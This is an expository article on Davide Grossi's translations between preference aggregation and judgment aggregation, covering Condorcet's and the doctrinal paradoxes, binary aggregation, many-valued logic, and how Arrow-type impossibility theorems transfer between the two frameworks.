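# Davide Grossi on unifying preference and judgment aggregation

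## Two aggregation problems and the yes/no table that holds both

Preference aggregation means combining several people's rankings of the same alternatives into one collective ranking, as when an electorate ranks candidates. Judgment aggregation means combining several people's yes/no verdicts on logically connected statements into one collective set of verdicts, as when a panel of judges must give their grounds along with their ruling. Both belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual opinions into a collective one. Majority voting has a similar problem in both, because the majority view can contradict itself even when every member's view is coherent.

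Davide Grossi, a logician and computer scientist who is now professor of Collective Decision Making and Computation at the University of Groningen, showed how to translate preference aggregation into judgment aggregation and vice versa. He developed the idea in a workshop paper, *From Preferences to Judgments and Back* (2008), a paper for the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems (2009), and a chapter in the proceedings of the LOFT 8 conference on logic and game theory (2010). He and Gabriella Pigozzi later placed it within the wider field in their textbook, *Judgment Aggregation* (2014).

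### Condorcet's paradox

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the discovery that majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, three voters might rank three alternatives as a≻b≻c, b≻c≻a and c≻a≻b, where a≻b means "a ranks above b". Two of the three put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a, so the group has no top alternative.

The same profile (the list of everyone's rankings) can be written as a table of yes/no answers. Each column is a statement, each voter fills in a row with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the bottom row shows the majority answer for each column.

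| | a≻b | b≻c | c≻a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (a≻b≻c) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 (b≻c≻a) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 (c≻a≻b) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These rankings allow no ties, so a no to a≻b means a yes to b≻a. Three yes/no answers give eight possible rows. Six of them describe rankings, one for each order of the three alternatives. The other two are 111, the cycle above, and 000, the same cycle reversed. Majority voting combined three of the six ranking rows into a row that does not describe a ranking.

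Grossi and Pigozzi point out that fixing an order of comparison does not help. If the chair puts a against b and then the winner against c, the meeting chooses c, but if the chair starts with a against c, the meeting chooses b. When each of three voters is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, a little under 6%. Niemi and Weisberg showed in 1968 that, under the same assumption and with many voters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of alternatives grows. Few people think the assumption is realistic, and Gerry Mackie has claimed that no real election ever produced a cycle. But real ballots seldom record complete rankings, so a cycle could easily go unnoticed.

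### The doctrinal paradox

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to a similar failure in courts in 1986, though Grossi and Pigozzi trace earlier descriptions of it as far back as Poisson in 1837. Suppose three judges vote on a lawsuit for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q), so liability is the compound statement "p and q".

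| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second judge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third judge | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third judge's row may look odd because it has a breach without a contract. The natural reading, given in Slavkovik's *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016), is that this judge thinks there was no contract, but that the defendant would have breached it if there had been one.

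Here a judge can answer p and q either way, and those two answers determine the third, so only four of the eight rows are permitted: 111, 100, 010 and 000. The majority row, 110, is not one of them. The court finds for the plaintiff if it votes on the grounds and draws the conclusion from them, but for the defendant if it votes only on liability.

Kornhauser and Sager saw this as a conflict between two procedures. Philip Pettit and Christian List later redescribed it as a contradiction within the set of statements that the group accepts, adding the legal rule as another statement on which the judges vote. Philippe Mongin, whom Grossi and Pigozzi quote, observed that this redescription treats premises and conclusions alike, which is questionable in a courtroom but convenient for a general theory. It also makes the comparison with Condorcet possible, because no column in Condorcet's table is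 a premise or a conclusion.

Kornhauser and Sager held that two people can have opposite preferences without either being wrong, because each is the final authority on her own preferences. Two judges who disagree about whether a contract existed, however, both accept that at least one of them is mistaken. Neither table shows this difference, since the rows contain only ones and zeros. Any unification the tables allow therefore covers coherence, meaning which combinations of answers a group may hold together, but not whether there is a truth for the group to find.

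### Binary aggregation

Without their headings, the two tables have the same format. A binary aggregation problem consists of a finite list of issues, each answered yes or no; a constraint that determines which rows of answers are allowed; and a group of people who each submit a feasible row, meaning one that satisfies the constraint. An aggregation rule turns each profile of rows into one collective row. In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2018) defines a paradox as a rule, a profile and a constraint such that every individual row satisfies the constraint and the collective row does not.

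The two paradoxes share more than a format. *Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints* (Grandi and Endriss, 2011) codes the rankings with a≻c in the last column, where the table above has c≻a. Condorcet's voters then submit 111, 010 and 100, and the majority is 110. These are the judges' rows with two judges swapped. The constraints still differ, because the rankings in this coding exclude only 110 and 001, while contract law also excludes 101 and 011. Voters can therefore produce a cycle from rows that consistent judges could not submit. For example, the rankings a≻c≻b, c≻b≻a and b≻a≻c give the rows 101, 000 and 011, with majority 001. List and Pettit had already warned that an instance of one paradox, rewritten in the terms of the other, is not always an instance of the other.

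Grandi found that both constraints include a requirement that ties three answers together. For the rankings in the first table, there must be at least one yes and at least one no among the three answers. For the court, there must be a no to p, a no to q, or a yes to liability. Majority voting is safe exactly when the whole constraint can be written as a list of either/or requirements with at most two answers in each. This is because any two majorities of the same group share a member, so if the majority row contained a forbidden pair of answers, some individual row would contain it too. Three majorities may have no member in common, and in both tables they have none.

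Larger problems also fit the format, though the constraint can be much longer for judgments than for rankings. For rankings, Grandi and Endriss use one issue for each ordered pair of alternatives and write the defining properties of a ranking into the constraint, whose length grows only polynomially with the number of alternatives. For judgments, they start from the agenda, which is the set of statements to accept or reject together with their negations. Each statement becomes an issue. The constraint requires, for each statement, a yes to it or its negation, and forbids a yes to all members of any minimal contradictory set, which can make it exponentially long. Checking a row against a constraint is quick, but checking a set of formulas for consistency is hard in general, so the contradictory sets have to be found in advance, when the agenda is translated into a constraint.

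The format is older than judgment aggregation as a field. Robert Wilson introduced it in 1975 as a generalisation of preference aggregation, and Ariel Rubinstein and Peter Fishburn extended it in 1986. *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) returned to it with a fixed set of feasible rows. Grandi and Endriss, in a version first presented in 2010, replaced the set with a logical formula, which lets them classify constraints by their shape. Grossi and Pigozzi's textbook has a short section on the format, which it calls "abstract aggregation". According to Slavkovik, authors tend to write "judgment aggregation" when they work with formulas and "binary aggregation" when they work with rows. Grossi's 2008 and 2009 papers use formulas interpreted in many-valued logic, and he reached his translation without this format.

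### Conditions on a rule

The paradoxes would matter less if some reasonable rule other than majority voting avoided them. To find out whether one does, social choice theorists list conditions that a rule ought to meet and work out which rules meet them all. Four terms recur throughout, and each is easy to picture on a table whose rows are people and whose columns are issues.

| Term | In words | On the table |
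|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | What everyone holds, the group holds. | A column of all ones gets a one at the bottom, a column of all zeros a zero. |
| Independence | The group's answer on an issue depends only on the individuals' answers on that issue. | If a column is the same in two profiles, its bottom entry is the same too. |
| Systematicity | Independence, plus the demand that the same pattern of answers gives the same result on every issue. | If any two columns match, even under different headings or in different profiles, their bottom entries match. |
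| Dictatorship | One fixed person's view always becomes the group's view. | The bottom row copies the same person's row in every profile. |

Suppose a court requires two votes out of three to find a contract or a breach, but all three to find liability. This rule satisfies independence because it decides each column by looking at that column alone. It violates systematicity because two yes votes are enough in the contract and breach columns but not in the liability column. Systematicity also requires a rule to treat yes and no alike, because the agenda contains negations and the rule must treat all statements on the agenda alike.

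Majority voting with an odd number of people satisfies unanimity, independence and systematicity, and is not dictatorial, but it doesn't guarantee that the bottom row of the table is feasible. A dictatorship does, because the bottom row just copies the dictator's row, which was already feasible.

### Arrow's theorem as a theorem about judgments

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking is a dictatorship if it satisfies unanimity and independence. The theorem assumes that there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, two or more, and that the rule returns a ranking for every possible profile of individual rankings. Unanimity means that when everyone ranks x above y, so does the group. Independence means that the group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders those two. When rankings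 may contain ties, the dictator's strict preferences bind the group, but the group may still rank one alternative above another when the dictator is indifferent between them.

After List and Pettit proved a first impossibility theorem for judgments in 2002, people asked whether judgment aggregation was a special case of Arrow's problem. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (2005, published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2007), Dietrich and List argued that Arrow's problem is instead a special case of judgment aggregation. They treat "x is strictly preferred to y" as a statement that a person can accept or reject, and build the properties of a strict ranking into the logic: no two alternatives are each preferred to the other, one of any two distinct alternatives is preferred to the other, and preference is transitive. Each strict ranking then corresponds to exactly one consistent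 and complete set of verdicts, and Arrow's conditions become unanimity and independence for judgments.

The theorem they apply covers any agenda whose statements are connected closely enough, in a sense they make precise. On such an agenda, any rule that accepts all consistent and complete verdicts as input, returns consistent and complete verdicts, and satisfies unanimity and independence is a dictatorship. They show that the agenda of strict preferences over three or more alternatives meets this condition, so Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows. Earlier derivations by List and Pettit and by Klaus Nehring needed extra conditions on the rule.

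Their proof has two stages, and for rankings one can follow both by hand. A coalition wins a statement if the group accepts the statement whenever exactly the members of that coalition accept it. Suppose coalition C wins a≻b, its members hold a≻b≻c, and everyone else holds b≻c≻a. The group accepts b≻c by unanimity, and it accepts a≻b because C wins a≻b. It must then accept a≻c, which only the members of C support, so C also wins a≻c. Repeating this argument shows that C wins x≻y for every pair of alternatives x and y, which strengthens independence to systematicity.

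Let C and D be two winning coalitions. Suppose the people in both hold a≻b≻c, those only in C hold c≻a≻b, those only in D hold b≻c≻a, and everyone else holds c≻b≻a. Exactly C supports a≻b and exactly D supports b≻c, so the group accepts both, and with them a≻c. But only the people in both coalitions support a≻c, so the overlap of two winning coalitions is also a winning coalition. With finitely many voters, repeated intersection leaves a person who belongs to every winning coalition. The group can never overrule that person, because the people who disagreed with him would have to form a winning coalition without him. Condorcet's profile is the smallest interesting case. If voters 1 and 3 can carry a≻b, and voters 1 and 2 can carry b≻c, then consistency would require the group to accept a≻c on voter 1's support alone.

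Dietrich and List note in a footnote that, for weak rankings, which are complete and transitive but allow ties, the same construction gives only a slightly weaker form of Arrow's theorem. The basic statement for these rankings is "x is at least as good as y", and independence for judgments requires the group's answer to depend only on individuals' answers to that statement. Arrow's condition also lets it depend on their answers to "y is at least as good as x". Independence for judgments is therefore the stricter condition, so a theorem that assumes it excludes fewer aggregation rules.

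Dietrich and List also left open the opposite reduction, from judgments to preferences, and suspected that it would be hard. It requires alternatives for people to rank. Single statements seemed unsuitable, because alternatives are supposed to exclude each other and a person can accept several statements at once. Whole sets of verdicts do exclude each other, but each person would have to rank all the possible sets, when a judgment rule requires only one from each person, and the ranking would not show the logical structure inside each set. Grossi's 2008 paper starts from Dietrich and List's result. He reaches the same reduction of preferences to judgments in another way, by reading a weak preference as an implication between statements that can be true to a degree, and this gives him a way to attempt the opposite reduction.

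## How Grossi translates rankings into judgments and back

People rank alternatives by comparing them with each other, but they judge a statement by accepting or rejecting it on its own. Grossi translates rankings into judgments by treating each alternative as a statement that can be true to a degree. Ranking x no higher than y then means accepting the implication "x → y".

### From a ranking to a row of judgments

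The construction starts from a weak ranking, where "x ≼ y" means that x ranks at most as high as y. By a theorem Gérard Debreu published in 1954, one can give each alternative x a number u(x) between 0 and 1 so that x ≼ y exactly when u(x) ≤ u(y). With finitely many alternatives, one can give the bottom tier a low number and each tier above it a higher one, with tied alternatives sharing a number. Any other numbers with the same order and the same ties represent the same ranking.

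The next step comes from many-valued logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In many of these logics "x → y" has the value 1 exactly when x is at most as true as y. Ordinary logic follows the same rule with only two values, since an implication fails there only when x is true and y is false. A person accepts an implication if it has the value 1 and rejects it if it has any lower value. Together, the two steps give

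x ≼ y if and only if u(x) ≤ u(y), if and only if the person accepts "x → y".

The table below applies this equivalence to three sets of numbers, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

| u(x), u(y), u(z) | x→y | y→x | y→z | z→y | x→z | z→x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers in the first two lines differ but are in the same order, so the judgments are the same. In the third line, x and y tie, so the person accepts the implication in both directions.

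Grossi calls an agenda containing only such implications an implicative agenda. With three alternatives, it has six implications, excluding trivial ones like "x → x", which gives 64 possible rows. Of any two numbers, one is at most as large as the other, so a person must accept at least one direction for each pair. That leaves three options per pair, or 27 rows. Transitivity excludes another 14. The remaining 13 rows match the 13 weak rankings of three alternatives one for one: six without ties, six with one tied pair, and one in which all three tie.

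The translation has to use many-valued consistency because two-valued logic cannot represent a ranking with three levels. Someone who ranks x above y above z rejects both "x → y" and "y → z". In two-valued logic, the first rejection makes y false and the second makes y true. Two-valued logic would therefore allow only the seven rankings of x, y and z that have at most two levels. The 2008 paper defines judgment sets by ordinary propositional consistency, which, taken literally, would exclude the other six. In their textbook, Grossi and Pigozzi accordingly describe preference aggregation as judgment aggregation "on many-valued logics".

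Having more than two truth values also changes what it means to reject a statement. An implication with the value 0.5 is not fully true, but its negation need not be fully true either. Grossi therefore builds the agenda by pairing "this statement has the value 1" with "this statement has some other value", and a person must choose one of the two. In two-valued logic, this is equivalent to pairing each statement with its negation.

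Grossi applies the translation to a version of Condorcet's paradox that allows ties. The voters judge "y → x", "z → y" and "z → x", and their rows are 111, 100 and 010, the same as those of the three judges in the contract case. The majority row is 110, so the group ranks y at most as high as x, and z at most as high as y, but z above x.

### Axioms or numbers

Dietrich and List add the axioms for a strict ranking to the logic. Without those axioms, a person could accept a cycle. Grossi needs no such axioms, because the relation ≤ between numbers is already complete and transitive. In the slides for his 2008 talk, Grossi called these approaches the "axiomatic way" and the "semantic way".

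Grossi's version covers ties, whereas Dietrich and List prove their theorem for strict rankings. But they point out that one can replace their axioms with those for a weak ranking, which allows ties, and three alternatives then give the same 13 feasible rows. They can also drop the completeness axiom to model partial rankings, in which a person may be unable to compare two alternatives. Grossi cannot do this with numbers between 0 and 1, since any two numbers are comparable. He listed partial orders as a topic for later work.

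The more important difference is that Grossi's alternatives are themselves statements, whereas in Dietrich and List's language they are only names, which "and" cannot join into a statement. Because Grossi's x and y have degrees of truth, "x and y" can have one too, and with it a place in the ranking. This makes it possible to translate in the other direction.

### From judgments to a ranking with two levels

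In two-valued logic every statement has the value 1 or 0. Grossi treats these values as ranks, so a set of verdicts becomes a ranking with the accepted statements on the upper level and the rejected ones on the lower. He calls the result a Boolean preference. It must follow the rules of logic, so "p and q" is on the upper level exactly when p and q both are, and "not p" is on the upper level exactly when p is not. The second judge in the contract case accepted p but rejected q and "p and q", so this judge ranks p above the other two, which are tied. A ranking with three levels is not Boolean, and neither is one with p and q on the upper level and "p and q" on the lower.

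Grossi's test case is a variant of the doctrinal paradox over the statements p, "p → q" and q. Dietrich and List illustrate it with a committee on climate, where p means that carbon dioxide emissions are above some threshold, q that there will be global warming, and "p → q" that emissions above the threshold will lead to warming. The last three columns of the table show which statements tie in each member's Boolean preference.

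| | p | p→q | q | p and p→q | p and q | q and p→q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie | tie | tie |
| Member 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | differ | differ | tie |
| Member 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | differ | tie | differ |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | differ | tie | tie |

By majority, p ties with q, and q ties with "p → q", but p does not tie with "p → q". This violates the transitivity of ties, so Grossi treats the paradox as another variant of Condorcet's. Transitivity fails for "ranks above" in the classic cycle, for "ranks at most as high as" in the version with ties, and for "ties with" here.

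This result depends on how the committee votes. The table records only whether two statements tie, so Member 2, who ranks p above "p → q", and Member 3, who ranks it below, both count as "differ". If the committee instead votes on each weak comparison, as Grossi's voters do when they rank ordinary alternatives, two of the three members support p ≼ (p → q) and two support the reverse, so the two statements tie. The other pairs also tie, so the group's ranking is a three-way tie. That ranking is coherent, and the paradox disappears.

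The contradiction returns when Grossi gives the committee a fixed point of comparison, the constant ⊤. Because ⊤ is always true, everyone ranks it at the top, and a person accepts a statement exactly when it ties with ⊤. In the climate committee, a majority puts p level with ⊤ and q below it, yet the vote on weak comparisons still makes p and q tie, which contradicts the other two results.

⊤ is necessary even for representing a single person's verdicts. Without it, someone who accepts p, q and "p and q" has the same ranking as someone who rejects all three, because both place the three statements on one level. The four rows of verdicts that contract law permits therefore produce only three rankings. With ⊤ included, the statements are level with it for the person who accepts them all and below it for the person who rejects them all.

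Grossi and Pigozzi's textbook describes the reverse translation as using "dichotomous" preferences, a looser term than "Boolean". A dichotomous preference divides alternatives into an upper and a lower group, as approval voters do when they approve some candidates and not others. Neither group may be empty, and the alternatives have no logical connections. Boolean preferences allow an empty group but must respect "and", "or" and "not".

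Dietrich and List doubted this reduction because alternatives are supposed to exclude each other. Grossi allows compatible ones. Each person ranks only the statements on the agenda, not whole sets of verdicts. However, both the individuals and the group are limited to Boolean rankings. Grossi acknowledges in his slides that this gives up Arrow's assumption of an unrestricted domain, which lets people submit any ranking. The logical connections between statements become limits on which rankings are permitted.

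The two translations therefore impose different restrictions. Turning rankings into judgments allows every weak ranking, but all the resulting statements are implications. When judgments become rankings, people can still judge any compound statement but can rank statements on only two levels. Judgment aggregation is a special case of preference aggregation only if a problem with such a restricted set of rankings counts as preference aggregation.

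### Rankings of compound statements

Grossi's slides suggest a more general framework that contains both problems. It allows compound statements, as in judgment aggregation, and many levels, as in preference aggregation.

| | Basic statements only | Compound statements |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Dichotomous preferences | Judgment aggregation |
| Any number of levels | Preference aggregation | The general framework |

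To rank compound statements one needs a rule for their values. Grossi gives "p and q" the smaller of the values of p and q, and "p or q" the larger. He then requires the implication to fit "and" in the following way: for any value c, min(u(p), c) ≤ u(q) exactly when c ≤ u(p → q). In other words, u(p → q) is the largest c for which min(u(p), c) does not exceed u(q). If u(p) ≤ u(q), every c meets this condition, so the largest is 1. If u(p) is greater than u(q), c can be no larger than u(q). Hence

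u(p → q) = 1 if u(p) ≤ u(q), and u(p → q) = u(q) otherwise.

These are the rules of Gödel-Dummett logic. For example, if u(p) = 1 and u(q) = 0.5, then "p → q" has the value 0.5, and a person with these values rejects it. If 0 and 1 are the only values, the rules reduce to those of ordinary logic, so Boolean preferences are the two-valued case.

Several other many-valued logics also give "p → q" the value 1 exactly when u(p) ≤ u(q), and any of them would work for ranking basic alternatives. Grossi chooses the minimum for "and" as the most straightforward candidate, but a stronger reason to prefer it is that the rank of "p and q" then doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. With the "strong and" of Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, it does. The value of the strong "p and q" is u(p) + u(q) − 1, or 0 if that is negative. If p, q and r have the values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, it has the value 0.1 and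 ranks below r. With 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, which represent the same ranking of p, q and r, it has the value 0.7 and ranks above r. The minimum is 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so it ranks above r both times.

The minimum is also very restrictive. Only three of the 13 weak rankings of p, q and "p and q" respect it: either all three tie, or "p and q" ties with whichever of p and q ranks lower. Nobody may rank "p and q" above both p and q, as a person would who wants a pair of shoes but has no use for a single one. Nor may anyone rank it below both, as a diner might with two dishes that are good separately but bad together. A group ranking combinations of goods or policies would need to express such ordinary preferences. Grossi left open what his extension could contribute to the study of preferences.

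### What the degrees mean

Suppose several prosecutors compare murder, suicide and natural death as explanations of the same death. One finds murder the most plausible, then suicide, then natural death, a ranking that the numbers 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 can represent. She therefore accepts "suicide → murder", by which she means only that suicide is at most as plausible as murder, not that if the victim committed suicide, then somebody murdered him.

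The degrees cannot be probabilities, because Gödel-Dummett logic gives a conjunction the smaller of its parts' values. "Murder and suicide" gets 0.5, the same as suicide alone, although the two explanations exclude each other and the probability of both would be 0. The rule also fails for independent events. The chance that two fair coins both land heads is lower than the chance that a particular one does, but the logic cannot rank a conjunction below both of its parts.

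Grossi's numbers do not measure strength of preference, because any numbers in the same order, such as 0.7, 0.69 and 0.01, would represent the prosecutor's ranking equally well. Dietrich and List note that their own translation covers only the part of Arrow's theory that deals with rankings, not numerical welfare, and Grossi's translation has the same limit. A degree of truth in his translation is a position in an order, and the word "truth" adds little unless the people involved have some further standard for what counts as fully true.

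A group should therefore not average the numbers. Suppose one person gives x and y the values 1 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.5. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, so x ranks higher. If the first person's values are 0.6 and 0.5 instead, her ranking is the same, but the averages are 0.4 and 0.5, so y ranks higher. This cannot happen in Grossi's framework, because the group combines only yes/no judgments on implications, not the degrees behind them.

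### Aggregating the degrees themselves

Numbers play a larger role in later work on many-valued judgments. In Herzberg's *Universal algebra for general aggregation theory* (2015), each person assigns a degree directly to every statement, and a rule combines these into a group degree for each statement. Herzberg uses Łukasiewicz's logic and assumes that the rule applies the same formula to every statement, accepts every coherent profile, returns a coherent result, and gives 0 to any statement to which everyone gives 0. He proves that on a rich enough agenda such a rule must preserve the logical operations, which means that the group's value for a compound statement must match the value calculated from the group's values for its parts.

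With only 0 and 1 as values and finitely many people, the rule is a dictatorship. With all values from 0 to 1, Herzberg concludes that the rule is linear, and he presents this as Kevin McConway's 1981 result that certain rules for combining probabilities are weighted averages. But under the conditions of Herzberg's theorem, a weighted average must give one person all the weight. Łukasiewicz's logic also has an ordinary "and" that takes the minimum. Suppose one person gives p the value 1 and q the value 0, another does the reverse, and their weights are w and 1 − w. The averages for p and q are then w and 1 − w, so the value of "p and q" must be the smaller of the two. But both people give "p and q" the value 0, so its average is 0, and one of the weights must be 0. The same argument shows that only one person in a larger group can have a nonzero weight. McConway's averages work for probabilities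 because the probability of "p and q" doesn't depend only on the probabilities of p and q.

*An Abstract Algebraic Logic View on Judgment Aggregation* (Esteban, Palmigiano and Zhao, 2016) extends Herzberg's approach to a wide class of logics, including intuitionistic, modal and relevance logics. The three were partly motivated by Dietrich's finding that some impossibility results no longer apply to many realistic agendas if one reads "if a then b" as a subjunctive conditional, about what would happen if a were true. Grossi's translation depends on an implication that compares degrees, so it does not carry over automatically to a logic with a different conditional.

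Degrees can also be non-numerical. *The problem of judgment aggregation in the framework of boolean-valued models* uses truth values from a Boolean algebra, such as the sets of members of a group. If the group's answer to each statement were the set of people who accept it, the answers would always be consistent, because the people who accept "p and q" are exactly those who accept both p and q. The paper attributes the problems of aggregation to the information lost when the group has to reduce each set to a yes or a no.

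## Which impossibility results carry over, and under what conditions

A theorem carries over between preference and judgment aggregation only if its assumptions keep their meaning in translation. They do so almost completely when rankings are translated into judgments, because every weak ranking becomes a feasible row. Translating judgments into rankings produces only Boolean rankings, which doesn't satisfy the assumption in Arrow's theorem that people may submit any ranking.

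### Arrow and Sen as theorems about judgments

In 2008 Grossi used the translation to show that every rule for aggregating weak rankings is a dictatorship if it satisfies unanimity and systematicity. His later work replaces systematicity with independence, which gives a version of Arrow's theorem. Like Dietrich and List, he derives it from a general theorem about judgment aggregation.

However, Grossi uses independence for judgments, which is stricter than Arrow's condition when rankings are weak. It requires the group's judgment on y ≼ x to depend only on who accepts y ≼ x, not on whether those people rank x above y or tie them. A rule that copies voter 1's ranking but lets voter 2 break voter 1's ties satisfies Arrow's condition but violates independence for judgments.

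| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | x and y tie | y above x | y above x |
| Profile B | x above y | y above x | x above y |

In both profiles, voter 1 accepts y ≼ x and voter 2 rejects it. The group rejects y ≼ x in profile A and accepts it in profile B, so the rule violates Grossi's condition. The rule satisfies Arrow's condition because the group's order of x and y depends only on how the two voters order them.

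This rule is not a counterexample to either theorem, since voter 1's strict preferences always prevail and Arrow counts that as a dictatorship. Grossi's corollary still holds because it assumes a stricter condition than Arrow does, and that condition also makes the dictator's ties binding. Suppose the dictator ties x and y. If he ranked x above y instead, the same people would accept y ≼ x, and so would the group. By Grossi's condition, the group must therefore accept y ≼ x when he ties them. The same argument applies to x ≼ y, so the group ties them as well.

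Grossi also derives a version of Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem, the "Paretian liberal". Sen's liberal condition, in its usual form, gives each of at least two people authority over one pair of alternatives. If that person ranks one of the two higher, the group must too. Sen proved that no rule that accepts every profile and never produces a cycle can satisfy both this condition and unanimity. The theorem does not assume independence.

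Suppose two law professors rank murder, suicide and natural death as explanations of the same death. Professor A has authority over how murder ranks against suicide, and Professor B over how suicide ranks against natural death. In the table, "murder → suicide" again means that murder is at most as plausible as suicide.

| | murder → suicide | suicide → natural death | natural death → murder |
|---|---|---|---|
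| Professor A: natural death, murder, suicide | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Professor B: suicide, natural death, murder | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Group | 0 (A decides) | 0 (B decides) | 0 (both agree) |

The group ranks murder above suicide, suicide above natural death, and natural death above murder, which is a cycle. Giving the professors authority over pairs with no alternative in common does not prevent cycles. If A puts x above y, B puts z above w, and both put w above x and y above z, the group's ranking is again a cycle.

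### Why Arrow's theorem does not transfer back

Some rules for Boolean rankings satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except the unrestricted domain. One of them, like approval voting, ranks items by how many people place them on their upper level. It puts p above q exactly when more people rank p above q than q above p. The rule therefore satisfies unanimity and Arrow's independence, and has no dictator. But the group's ranking can have three or more levels, and then it does not represent a set of verdicts.

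If the group's ranking is also limited to two levels, there must again be a dictator. Grossi proves this for dichotomous preferences over three or more alternatives, and observes that the logical connectives play no part in the result. That makes it a poor model of judgment aggregation, because an odd number of people can vote by majority on each of three logically unrelated statements and always reach consistent verdicts.

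The mismatch arises because Arrow's independence concerns only comparisons between items. Suppose voter 1 accepts p and rejects q, while voters 2 and 3 accept both. The majority accepts both, so p and q tie. Now let voter 3 reject both instead. The majority still accepts p but rejects q, so p ranks above q. Voter 3 ties p and q in both cases, so no voter's comparison of them has changed, but the group's has. Majority voting on statements therefore violates Arrow's independence while satisfying independence for judgments. This contradicts Grossi's claim that, on Boolean rankings, the condition for judgments implies Arrow's.

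Grossi then restates the conditions using ⊤, the statement that is always true. An item that ties with ⊤ is accepted, so these are the usual conditions for judgments, written in terms of rankings. Independence, for example, now means that whether an item ties with ⊤ in the group's ranking depends only on which people tie it with ⊤. He proves that if the agenda contains p, q and "p and q", every rule for Boolean rankings that satisfies the restated versions of unanimity and systematicity is a dictatorship. The result also holds with "or" or "if … then" in place of "and".

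His paper only sketches the proof, but there is a short one using winning coalitions. Systematicity means that the same coalitions are winning for every statement. Let C and D be winning coalitions, and suppose that exactly the members of C accept p and exactly the members of D accept q. The group accepts both, so it must accept "p and q", which only the people in both coalitions accept. The overlap of C and D is therefore also a winning coalition, and the rest of the proof is the same as for rankings.

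The proof of the 2008 theorem adapts Arrow's method to judgments rather than deriving the result from Arrow's theorem. Grossi and Pigozzi derive List and Pettit's original impossibility theorem, which concerns the same kind of agenda, directly from a theorem about judgments.

### Compound rankings with and without ⊤

Theorem 2 of Grossi's 2009 paper concerns rankings of compound statements. These rankings can have any number of levels, and "p and q" has the same rank as the lower of p and q. The idea of the proof works if ⊤ is among the ranked items, as it is in the paper's example. In that case, "p and q" ties with ⊤ exactly when p and q both do, so the argument from overlapping coalitions applies again.

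The argument fails if people rank only p, q and "p and q", as one can check directly. The three rankings that the minimum allows give these answers:

| | p ≼ q | q ≼ p | p ≼ (p and q) | q ≼ (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p below q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q below p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p and q tie | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table omits two comparisons, "(p and q) ≼ p" and "(p and q) ≼ q", because everyone always accepts them. The third column matches the first and the fourth matches the second, so the majority's answers in those columns match too. Every voter accepts p ≼ q or q ≼ p or both, so with an odd number of voters at least one gets a majority. The majority row is therefore always one of the three rows in the table. Majority voting is consistent and systematic here, satisfies unanimity and has no dictator.

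The impossibility arises only if the agenda contains more than p and q. Adding ⊤ is enough, and so is adding a third unrelated statement r, because people's rankings of p, q and r can then form Condorcet's cycle.

### Unanimity or rejection

Systematicity leads to dictatorship both for rankings of three alternatives and for judgments on p, q and "p and q". Independence alone leads to dictatorship only for the rankings. For the judgments, the group can accept a statement if everyone accepts it and otherwise reject it. This rule satisfies unanimity and independence, and it has no dictator when there are two or more people.

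In the contract case, the judges' rows are 111, 100 and 010. Every column contains a zero, so the rule gives 000. The court finds no contract, no breach and no liability, which is coherent. The rule gives a coherent result for every other profile too, because everyone accepts "p and q" exactly when everyone accepts p and everyone accepts q. In Condorcet's case, the rows for a≻b, b≻c and c≻a are 110, 011 and 101. The rule again gives 000, but here 000 is the reversed cycle, which is not feasible.

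The rule is not systematic, because one no is enough to reject a statement but one yes is not enough to accept it. List and Pettit's theorem assumes systematicity and so excludes the rule. Arrow's theorem needs only independence but requires a more closely connected agenda. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, write that the two theorems do not overlap, which left the relation between preference and judgment aggregation open. They credit Dietrich and List with connecting the two kinds of aggregation.

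### How closely connected an agenda must be

Grossi and Pigozzi use three properties of agendas to describe how statements are connected. An agenda is non-simple if it contains a minimal contradictory set of at least three statements. A contradictory set is minimal if removing any one statement makes it consistent, as with p, q and "not (p and q)". On a simple agenda, majority voting by an odd number of people always gives consistent verdicts. For example, Szegedy and Xu (2018), in *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit*, imagine a jury that votes on whether a suspect had a knife and whether he was the murderer. The only combination ruled out is answering no to the first question and yes to the second. This contradiction involves only two answers, so the agenda is simple.

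An agenda is evenly negatable if negating two members of some minimal contradictory set makes that set consistent. Condorcet's cycle a≻b, b≻c, c≻a is such a set, because reversing its first and last comparisons gives the ranking b≻a≻c. The agenda of p, q and "p if and only if q" is not evenly negatable. Its feasible rows are 111, 100, 010 and 001, which all contain an odd number of ones, so every infeasible row contains an even number. Changing two answers in an infeasible row keeps that number even, so the row stays infeasible.

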